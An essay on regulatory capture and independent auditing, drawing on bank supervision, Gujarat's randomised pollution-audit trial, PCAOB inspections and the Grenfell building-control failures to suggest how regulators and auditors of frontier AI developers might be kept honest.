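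Investors also seem to value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to their industry, on the day they announced such a hire. Investors may expect favours, or they may simply value the expertise. Under the second explanation, often called the schooling explanation, officials who hope to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to make the rules demanding and enforce them thoroughly.

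These studies probably disagree because the examiners' jobs differ, not just because the studies use different methods. A patent examiner decides alone on an application from an identifiable firm. Bank examiners work in teams, and the small banks in the alternating programme can rarely offer them the best jobs in finance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that the revolving door's effect differs between agencies and roles. An evaluator who judges one frontier developer while hoping to work there resembles the patent examiner more than the bank examiner.

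### Examiners who work inside the bank

The alternating programme covered only banks rated 1 or 2. Among these, banks supervised by the Federal Reserve had to have under $10 billion in assets, and most of those supervised by the FDIC had less than $250 million. At the largest American banks, regulators have instead used resident examiners, who work inside the bank for long periods. Government evaluators would be in much the same position under proposals to place them inside AI companies.

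The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis. In 2009, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim had free access to staff and wrote a confidential report. According to Common Dreams (2014), several people told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to banks and so were less aggressive in finding and following up problems. One supervisor called the experience "regulatory capture".

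Much of what Beim found concerned the New York Fed's hierarchy. Examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting a superior, and managers watered down findings through layers of vetting and a search for consensus. Gatekeepers used their control over access to protect the banks they supervised. Even an examiner who stayed fully independent of the bank could therefore have had a finding dropped before anyone outside the agency saw it. Beim relied on interviews after a disaster, when people tend to remember warnings more clearly, and did not compare the New York Fed with a regulator that kept its examiners off-site.

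A later dispute at the New York Fed involved one such finding. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra said her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion, and she secretly recorded meetings with them. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 after about seven months and denied that the finding was the reason. A court later dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether Goldman's policy was adequate.

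After a panel of foreign supervisors reviewed its work in 2013, the OCC introduced a formal rotation of examiners among large and midsize banks and expanded a group of lead experts who compare how different banks handle the same risk. It also began moving resident teams out of the banks' buildings and into its own offices. The changes overlapped, and no group of banks kept the old system for comparison, so the effect of each change is unknown.

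Regulators can also miss a problem they have been told about, even when they have resident examiners with access to the bank. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's internal review in 2017 found that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the sales incentives. The examiners had raised the matter with a senior manager, but the review found no record that they had investigated further.

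### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. It had a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so state and federal supervisors shared responsibility for it, but it was far too large for the alternating examination programme. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision.

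Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted shortcomings in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They intended to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they finished doing so. Staff also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required improvements, but never delivered it.

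The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also described a change in supervisory policy. Staff reported pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. That pressure could have delayed action even if supervisors knew the facts and were not swayed by friendships or job offers. The bank had also tripled in size in about two years. Partway through that growth, supervisors moved it to a team for larger institutions, so new staff had more to learn just as the risks were growing.

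Barr favoured stricter regulation, and Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a review directed by one governor was not independent. The dates are harder to dispute than the explanation of why staff were slow. They show that an agency should record how long it takes to require a remedy after noticing a problem, as well as how many problems it finds. A regulator of AI developers could easily keep such a record, and would need it even more, because a developer may release several models in the time those supervisors took to draft one agreement.

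### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Bowman became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in June 2025 and set out to narrow what examiners do. In principles published that November, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and give less attention to procedures and documentation. It also told them to rely as far as possible on the work of a bank's main state or federal supervisor. Bowman planned to cut the staff of the supervision division in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

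In the same month, the Federal Reserve made it easier for a large bank to count as well managed by no longer disqualifying banks with a "deficient" mark in only one of three areas. Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, opposed the change. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal criticisms mainly to violations of banking law and practices that could cause a bank material financial harm. The OCC also dropped its fixed examination requirements for community banks, effective January 2026, leaving examiners to adjust their work to each bank's size and risk.

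Supporters can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners wrote dozens of findings while the danger from rising interest rates grew. On this view, they did what Lipsky's theory predicts and checked paperwork because faults there are easier to prove. But poor procedures are often the only visible sign of trouble before losses appear, and an examiner who has to show likely financial harm must wait longer to act. The instruction to rely on other supervisors also fits poorly with the evidence that state examiners were more lenient. It is too soon to tell from bank failures which side is right, because weak supervision can go unnoticed for years while the economy is growing.

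### What rotation, relocation and a second supervisor cost

Newly assigned restaurant inspectors in Florida reported more violations, because rotation breaks up friendships and brings in a new perspective. However, states with more experienced bank examiners gave stricter ratings. These results are compatible, because an examiner can have long experience of banking without a long acquaintance with any one bank. Agencies can achieve this by moving examiners between banks.

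Rotation is harder with frontier developers because there are so few of them. An evaluator might return to the same company within a few years, after seeing its competitors' secrets. Moving only part of a team at a time would preserve some of the team's knowledge of each developer. Rotation cannot help where managers suppress findings, as Beim described, because the new evaluator reports to the same managers.

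Relocation should weaken cultural capture with less loss of expertise, since the same examiners can keep supervising the same bank from their own office. But they lose the casual conversations in which an employee mentions a worry that isn't written down anywhere, and they may depend more on what the bank chooses to send. For an AI regulator, direct access to test logs and models might make up for much of that loss, but the developer's staff would still need a private way to raise concerns with the regulator.

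Alternating between two supervisors revealed that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, which would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it also gave each bank a break from the stricter supervisor. Before the programme, state-chartered banks had faced both supervisors in the same period. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions in the eight quarters before and after alternation began. Relative to the others, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved, but they held slightly less equity and reported fewer bad loans. Banks had tended to admit to more bad loans under federal supervision, so the fall probably reflects less disclosure rather than better lending.

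Joint examination keeps the stricter supervisor present, and it also made Belgian labour inspectors stricter. It costs more, and someone must have the authority to settle disagreements between the supervisors. A congressional investigation found that inconsistent oversight by two federal agencies had delayed action at Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008. Agarwal and colleagues recommend tripwires, conditions fixed in advance that let the more distant supervisor intervene, especially in hard times and at large institutions. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by letting a second team take over when a serious finding stays open for a set number of days.

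## What changes when the company no longer chooses and pays its auditor

Small banks in the alternating programme had no say in which supervisor came next, but a company that needs a private audit usually chooses and pays its own auditor. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor who reports bad news can lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

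### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control industrial pollution. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants, and those with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the board.

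The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet the board, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The board reviewed the reports only cursorily.

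Audit prices supported this low opinion. Plants that disclosed their fees reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around $800. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

### Changing who chose, paid and checked

The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants moved to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of about $900 was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

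Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They visited each plant unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not which readings would be checked.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They calculated a gap for each pollutant:

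gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

Dividing by the standard deviation put all the pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the gaps for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average fee stayed at $900, so the bonus did not raise the total cost.

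Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. They kept the results of these visits from the board and did not use them to set anyone's pay.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, while the back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of back-check readings fell in that range.

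The back-checks did not show the cluster of readings just under the limit that appeared in the auditors' reports. They would have shown it if plants had aimed to finish just under the limit to save money, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. Some had apparently written down a safe figure without measuring anything, even for plants that were cleaner than that. Doing so was a coping shortcut as well as a lie, and it suited auditors who charged less than the work cost.

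Some of the gap may have been genuine. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, much as later restaurants on an inspector's round could clean up. But plants under both systems knew their audit dates, so advance notice cannot easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new one:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
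| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average amount by which auditors under-reported pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 percent. But the first two rows show that auditors in the new system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

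In the trial's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems, so the same firms could be compared under two sets of incentives. A firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit when the plant belonged to the new system, which suggests that the reform had not simply attracted more honest auditors. This fits Makkai and Braithwaite's conclusion from nursing homes that capture depends more on the situation than on the inspector's character.

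### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

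The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants that had been far above them. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punished violations. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10 percent of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity. For plants above ten times the limit, the share was more than 70 percent. Plants therefore had much more to fear from an honest audit if they were far above the limit.

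The estimated drop in pollution is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to believe the extreme readings, because the same plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad. Still, the evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

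Honest auditors also can't report on a plant that never files an audit. About 30 percent of plants in each group filed nothing in a given year, and the dirtiest plants in the old system seem to have been especially likely not to file. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked the penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and that the cost estimate leaves out part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

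An AI developer would have a similar reason to change its behaviour only if the regulator acted on the auditor's findings and the penalty was large enough to matter, which is uncertain under California's law.

### Why no single part can take the credit

Plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot measure what each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. An auditor paid more but not back-checked could keep the money and keep inventing readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

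The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the change. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly added about $520 to the cost of an audit, while the fee rose by only $420, so on average honest work at the new fee was less profitable than faking it had been at the old one. But an auditor who expected to lose future assignments after a bad back-check would still have had a reason to work honestly.

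Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus affected what auditors reported. Under the new system, reported pollution fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. The researchers attribute the decline to plants becoming cleaner and the jump to the bonus.

New auditors may also have contributed to the jump. The researchers allocated auditors again at the start of the second year, so many plants probably had a new one. These auditors may have reported more than their predecessors, as new restaurant inspectors did in Florida. That would suggest that part of the first year's drift came from auditors growing less attentive as they got to know a plant.

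Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. When the colleges began their research visits to plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client there back-checked reported more accurately at other such plants, presumably because they realised that a back-check could now happen anywhere. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A back-check of pollution produces a number that auditors can reasonably treat as correct. But a second team's judgment of whether a developer's cybersecurity is "adequate" is another opinion, and a bonus for matching it would reward auditors for guessing what the second team will think. A regulator could still pay for accuracy on facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests listed in its report and what scores the model got.

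### Extra inspections that achieved little

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on the government's own inspections. It covered 960 plants in three districts, and 481 of them received extra visits, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Each of the 481 was to have at least one inspection in the first quarter and a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. The board's staff could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

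Inspections roughly doubled, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations and threatened more plants with closure, according to preliminary results in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the trial's funder. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The report attributed the small drop to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

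The final paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), put more weight on how the visits were distributed. It found that the random visits uncovered fewer extreme violators than the visits staff chose themselves. When choosing, staff concentrated heavily on suspected polluters. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that staff expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten.

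The researchers estimated the value of this choice by modeling a regulator that has a rough idea of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they should reduce it most. They used the experiment to estimate how plants respond to inspections, then simulated other ways of allocating them. In the simulation, inspections that the staff targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This result depends on the model as well as on the trial.

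Random selection helped in the audit trial and wasted effort in the inspection trial because it removed different choices. In the audit trial, the company could no longer choose an auditor who would report what it wanted. Nothing useful was lost, because the company's knowledge of which auditors were lenient served only the company. In the inspection trial, the regulator's staff could no longer choose which plants to inspect, and their knowledge of which plants were dirty had been helping them find serious violations.

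This also qualifies the suggestion from the study of German factory inspections that agencies could choose the next plant at random while allowing for risk. The allowance for risk may matter more than the random choice. The German inspectors used some of their discretion to save driving time, while Gujarat's staff apparently used theirs to find polluters. Discretion is worth keeping where the person using it knows something relevant and has no stake in the result.

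Better audits could make that discretion more valuable. In the 2018 paper, the board's staff made good use of their information about pollution, but the information was poor. With truthful audit reports, they could better decide where to send inspectors. An AI regulator could likewise use random back-checks to keep auditors honest, while leaving evaluators free to spend most of their time on the models that worry them.

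### How India copied the reform

Gujarat's pollution board approved changes to the audit system in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Since March 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither the plants nor the board's staff can choose them. Academic experts also recheck some of the auditors' work, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, an account by the funder, 3ie.

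Unlike in the trial, plants in the statewide scheme pay for their own audits, though the fee is fixed, according to J-PAL's case study. An auditor who is randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee cannot win business by being lenient, so it may not matter much who pays. But the trial tested payment from a central pool, and the accounts of the statewide scheme do not mention a bonus for accuracy, so the 80 percent fall in false reports may not carry over.

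3ie attributes the reform's adoption partly to local politics. The courts were already monitoring industrial pollution in Gujarat, residents were campaigning against it, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system had failed. Frontier developers might be less willing to give up their choice of auditor.

India's national government followed ten years later. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors and bar them from checking projects in which they have a financial interest or for which they prepared the environmental assessment. But another clause lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's duties, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. If companies can use audits they commissioned themselves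 to show compliance, the old incentive returns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, argues that unclear authority and weak transparency could also damage the auditors' credibility.

### Factories and cars

Gujarat's polluters were small and medium-sized plants, and their auditors mainly measured pollution. Research on other private auditors has found similar leniency in more varied work, though these studies did not randomly assign who paid the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 factories in 66 countries. One large firm conducted all the audits, checking whether the factories met the labour standards that multinational companies set for their suppliers.

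Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the multinational buying its goods did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men. The study draws on Lipsky and treats auditors as people with habits and relationships as well as financial interests. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), Short, Toffel and Hugill's summary of an earlier version, explicitly links the study to his work on street-level bureaucracy.

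The factories that paid for their own audits may have been better run, and so had fewer violations to report. Without back-checks, the records cannot fully rule this out. But the pattern matches the one in Gujarat, where back-checks showed what auditors had left out. The finding about returning auditors also matches the restaurant studies.

Training and experience may help because some violations are easy to hide. Managers of the audit firm told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn to detect child labour even when no children are present during the audit. The study also describes a Pakistani factory that auditors certified in 2012 under a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

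Most American states that require vehicle-emissions tests leave them to private garages, and drivers can usually choose which garage to use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

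The researchers argue that competition is especially likely to encourage misconduct when sellers can't compete on price. If a regulator copies only part of the Gujarat reform, fixing the audit fee but still letting companies choose their auditors, leniency becomes one of the few things an auditor can offer to attract clients. Accrediting more AI auditors could also encourage leniency, since a developer with ten to choose from can find a lenient one more easily than a developer with two.

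An auditor's concern for its reputation for accuracy might counter the pressure to please the company that pays it, if investors or customers value accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with such a reputation could charge more even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to matter more in concentrated markets, where each firm has more to lose, but add that it did not keep American auditors and credit-rating agencies reliable. In one study they cite, the ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the first agency had more business to lose from the company.

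### Inspecting the auditors instead

The American system for auditing company accounts is a compromise between the auditee-pays model and the Gujarat reform. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, also supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it.

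| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | How anyone checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | Rarely, despite a power to decertify |
| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | New measurements for 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed rate | Academic experts recheck some work |
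| American company accounts | The company | The company, at a negotiated price | The PCAOB inspects selected audits |

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and examine the working papers, in which auditors record what they tested and why they accepted the results. They do not audit the company again. Unlike a back-check in Gujarat, which could reveal that a reading was false, a PCAOB inspection mainly reveals whether the auditor had enough evidence for an opinion, and an opinion could be correct even without enough evidence.

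The best evidence that these inspections improve audits comes from foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Some of their governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections became possible.

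The evidence on earnings suggests that the accounts themselves improved, so the increase in warnings probably reflects more than greater caution among auditors. In an earlier study, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that hundreds of small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, and that those leaving tended to do poorer work. Neither study compared inspection with taking the choice of auditor away from the company, so inspection may have fixed only part of the problem.

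The PCAOB's own staff then became a weak point. In 2015, KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had poor inspection results and hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Other PCAOB employees, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on later plans. Partners used the information to review and improve the working papers for the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG reported the leak in 2017 after one of its employees raised it, and in 2019 paid the SEC a $50 million penalty that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

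The leak involved both the revolving door and a flaw in timing. KPMG could benefit from the list because it could still alter the papers after learning which audits the board had chosen. A regulator of AI auditors could require them to file a fixed copy of their records, including raw test results, before anyone chooses which audits to inspect. A leaked list would then be much less useful, and fewer people would have a reason to offer a job in exchange for it.

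The PCAOB also depends on continued political support. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The provision did not survive in the Senate, but the SEC's new chair asked the head of the PCAOB to resign that summer. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the PCAOB that was about 9 percent smaller than the 2025 budget. In early 2026, it appointed Demetrios Logothetis to chair the PCAOB. He is a former partner at Ernst & Young, which the PCAOB inspects.

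## What building-control failures show

The back-checks in Gujarat showed how often auditors filed false readings, but not how any one auditor came to sign a false report. A public inquiry can trace a single decision because it can demand emails and files and question witnesses under oath. The most detailed inquiry into inspection concerns Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of public housing in London where a fire killed 72 people on June 14, 2017. The fire spread over the outside through cladding that contractors had added in a refurbishment completed the year before.

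Building control is the English system in which council employees and private inspectors check building work against safety law. The inspector for Grenfell Tower worked for the local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) called building control "the last line of defence" and found that it had "wholly failed" to protect the public.

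### One word in the guidance

The law required a building's external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", which is a standard rather than a rule. The government also published guidance, Approved Document B, describing ways to meet that standard, but a builder who followed the guidance could still break the law.

Two paragraphs of the guidance mattered at Grenfell. Paragraph 12.6 required the outer surface of a wall on a tall building to have a fire rating of Class 0 or its European equivalent. Paragraph 12.7 required "any insulation product, filler material" and similar items in the wall to be of limited combustibility. Grenfell's panels had a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic, between two thin aluminium sheets. The aluminium surface could satisfy paragraph 12.6, so whether the panels complied depended largely on whether the polyethylene counted as "filler".

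Brian Martin, the civil servant who added the word "filler", thought it applied to cladding panels. After a cladding fire in Manchester in 2005, a housebuilding body warned the government about "metal cladding panels that use polystyrene as a filler", as the journalist Peter Apps reported from the inquiry. Martin then helped to redraft the paragraph in the building guidance. But he never defined the new word, consulted on its meaning or pointed it out to the industry, according to Inside Housing's *Government official lulled seniors into false sense of security*. The word appeared under a heading about insulation, so many readers assumed it applied only to insulation.

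The inquiry rejected Martin's reading. It concluded that "filler" naturally meant the foam or fibre that builders use to close gaps, and it had seen no evidence that anyone in the industry called a panel's core "filler" before the fire. Beryl Menzies, the inquiry's own expert on building control, thought the guidance required every part of the wall to be of limited combustibility, but the inquiry rejected that reading too. The inquiry and its expert disagreed about one paragraph after years of study, so inspectors who have only a few hours will probably disagree as well.

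Someone asked Martin about the word "filler" in February 2016, while the refurbishment was still under way. He replied that it could reasonably cover the core of a panel, but left designers and inspectors free to decide otherwise.

The ambiguity in the guidance explains only part of the failure. Grenfell's insulation plainly came under paragraph 12.7 and was not of limited combustibility, so it did not comply on any reading of the guidance. The panels also had to meet the legal standard, whatever the guidance meant. But the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that many construction professionals treated the guidance as a definitive statement of the law, and that many believed a Class 0 panel was safe on any building. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treat following a code of practice as proof that a model is safe.

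### From the drawings to the certificate

John Hoban, a senior surveyor with more than 25 years at the council, handled most of the Grenfell application. The inquiry's account shows several points at which a closer look could have stopped the cladding:

| Date | What happened | What Hoban could have done |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | The architect applied for approval without supporting drawings | Rejected the application |
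| September 2014 | Drawings arrived that showed zinc panels, although the designers had moved on to aluminium ones, and did not identify the insulation | Asked what the wall would contain |
| November 2014 | Hoban told the architect that approval would follow shortly | Waited for the fire brigade's comments and for details that the council's fire engineer said were missing |
| May to August 2015 | Hoban made no site visits for three months while contractors were installing the cladding | Checked the insulation and the barriers meant to stop fire spreading behind the panels |
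| July 2016 | The council certified that the finished work complied | Asked for evidence about the wall as built |

Hoban recalled approving the plans on condition that the façade complied with the relevant section of the guidance. This left the applicant to judge whether the façade complied, which Hoban was supposed to do himself. Nobody could find a written record of the condition, or any sign that the council had sent its formal decision.

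Hoban said the application went ahead because he was trying to "work with" the applicant. He knew the architect and the fire consultants from a neighbouring project and trusted them. Someone from the cladding contractor had probably told him that other tall buildings used similar materials. The architect's staff told the inquiry that they had relied on the consultants, the contractor and building control to check that the materials were suitable. Several professionals had seen the plans, but their apparent agreement meant little because each was relying on the others. An AI regulator could make the same error by counting a developer's report, an auditor's opinion and an outside evaluation as three checks when all rest on the same test.

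Hoban's working conditions were close to those Lipsky described. The council had cut the department's staff substantially in 2013 and begun assigning jobs by area, regardless of their size or complexity. Hoban remembered having 120 to 130 projects at once and coming in at weekends. The manager denied that the department was overstretched, but had written in notes that Hoban was struggling to make site visits. Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell reviewing 130 projects* reported that Hoban left the council in 2017 in frustration, saying "I wasn't able to do the job how I was taught to do it".

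But more time might not have been enough. Before Grenfell, Hoban had never worked on a project that added cladding to a residential tower. He had not read the main industry guidance on cladding fires and did not think an inspector was qualified to interpret test data. The council's only specialist fire engineer advised on escape routes and access for firefighters, and on other matters only if asked. In October 2015, Hoban's deputy manager attended a meeting where surveyors learned that one manufacturer had confirmed its insulation was combustible. The contractors used some of that manufacturer's insulation at Grenfell, but the inquiry found no sign that the news reached Hoban.

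The evidence has gaps because the council lost the paper file and Hoban's notebooks, and routinely discarded some documents when it closed a file. The inquiry therefore relied on Hoban's memory for many details and did not always trust it. For example, he testified that he remembered checking the panels' certificate, but the inquiry treated this as unreliable because none of his written statements had mentioned it. The main findings are more secure because Hoban and the council admitted most of the failures.

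### Certifiers and inspectors with customers to keep

Even an inspector who checked the paperwork carefully would have come across misleading claims. Hoban said he had looked up the insulation online and accepted a statement that it was suitable for tall buildings. The statement was based on a fire test of one complete wall, which does not show how the insulation would behave behind different panels. Hoban did not check whether Grenfell's wall had the same design.

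The inquiry blamed the manufacturers for systematic dishonesty but also criticised the organisations that certified their products. The British Board of Agrément, which had certified the cladding panels, depended on fees from manufacturers. The inquiry concluded that the Board had failed to manage the conflict between keeping these customers and investigating their products rigorously. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council inspectors, had issued a certificate for the insulation that repeated the manufacturer's claims without proper scrutiny, and inspectors had reason to trust it because it came from their own organisation.

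Private inspectors faced a similar conflict. Since the 1980s, developers in England had been able to hire a private "approved inspector" instead of using the council. The inspector's income depended on the developers whose work it checked, as in other arrangements where the audited party pays the auditor. The inquiry found that the National House Building Council, a large private inspector, had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation.

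Grenfell is weak evidence against private inspection, because a public employee approved the cladding. Competition may have influenced how that employee saw the job, since councils could lose work to private rivals. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry described a widespread belief, among council inspectors as well as builders, that building control exists to serve applicants, but it did not establish that competition caused this belief. The randomised trial in Gujarat is much better evidence of what happens when companies choose their auditors.

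### How many similar approvals ended well

After the fire, the government identified similar panels on about 500 other tall buildings in England. Most of these buildings never had a serious fire, so the people who approved them had no sign that anything was wrong. Each new building with the panels made the next approval seem safer, as the contractor's reassurance to Hoban illustrates.

An inquiry that begins with a disaster cannot show how often the same shortcuts did no harm. It also cannot show how many overworked inspectors rejected such cladding, because those decisions left nothing to investigate. The inquiry acknowledged that it had no evidence of how similar materials came to be used on other buildings. It could explain in detail how Hoban's workload contributed to poor decisions, but estimating how workload affects inspectors would require comparing busy inspectors with less busy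 ones.

The Australian state of Victoria has allowed private building surveyors to issue permits since 1994. In 2011, the state's auditor-general reported that 96 percent of a sample of permits did not comply with minimum building and safety standards. Many of the faults were gaps in the surveyors' files, so the figure does not mean that nearly every building was dangerous. It also does not show that private payment was to blame, because the auditor-general had no comparable sample from a system without it. But a sample like this can show that poor work is routine, which an inquiry into one building cannot.

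Three years later, a cigarette started a fire on a balcony of Lacrosse, a Melbourne apartment tower. The flames climbed to the roof within minutes through panels that also had a polyethylene core, but nobody died. Lacrosse had working sprinklers, which Grenfell's flats lacked. A private surveyor had approved Lacrosse's panels and later defended the decision by citing a clause in the Australian building code about "bonded laminated materials". In 2019 a tribunal rejected that reading and assigned the surveyor's firm a third of the responsibility.

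A public inspector in London and a private one in Melbourne both approved the same type of panel, under guidance or rules that did not clearly prohibit it. Changing who employs the inspector would not have fixed the wording, and Hoban would still have lacked time to visit the site even if the wording had been clearer.

### What England changed

In 2017 the government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the national Health and Safety Executive, to review building regulations and fire safety. Her final report, published in May 2018, described an industry in which many people did not know the rules or did not care about them, and regulators seldom enforced them. It recommended that developers of tall residential buildings no longer be able to choose their own regulator. Hackitt also wanted the law to set outcomes and make builders responsible for achieving them, because detailed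 guidance encouraged people to look for loopholes.

Ministers nevertheless added a strict rule in December 2018, banning combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall, apart from listed exemptions. An inspector applying the ban does not have to decide what counts as filler. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry later called for a complete overhaul of Approved Document B. It recommended cautious guidance that people could follow with confidence, reviewed at least once a year, because new materials had made the old assumptions unsafe.

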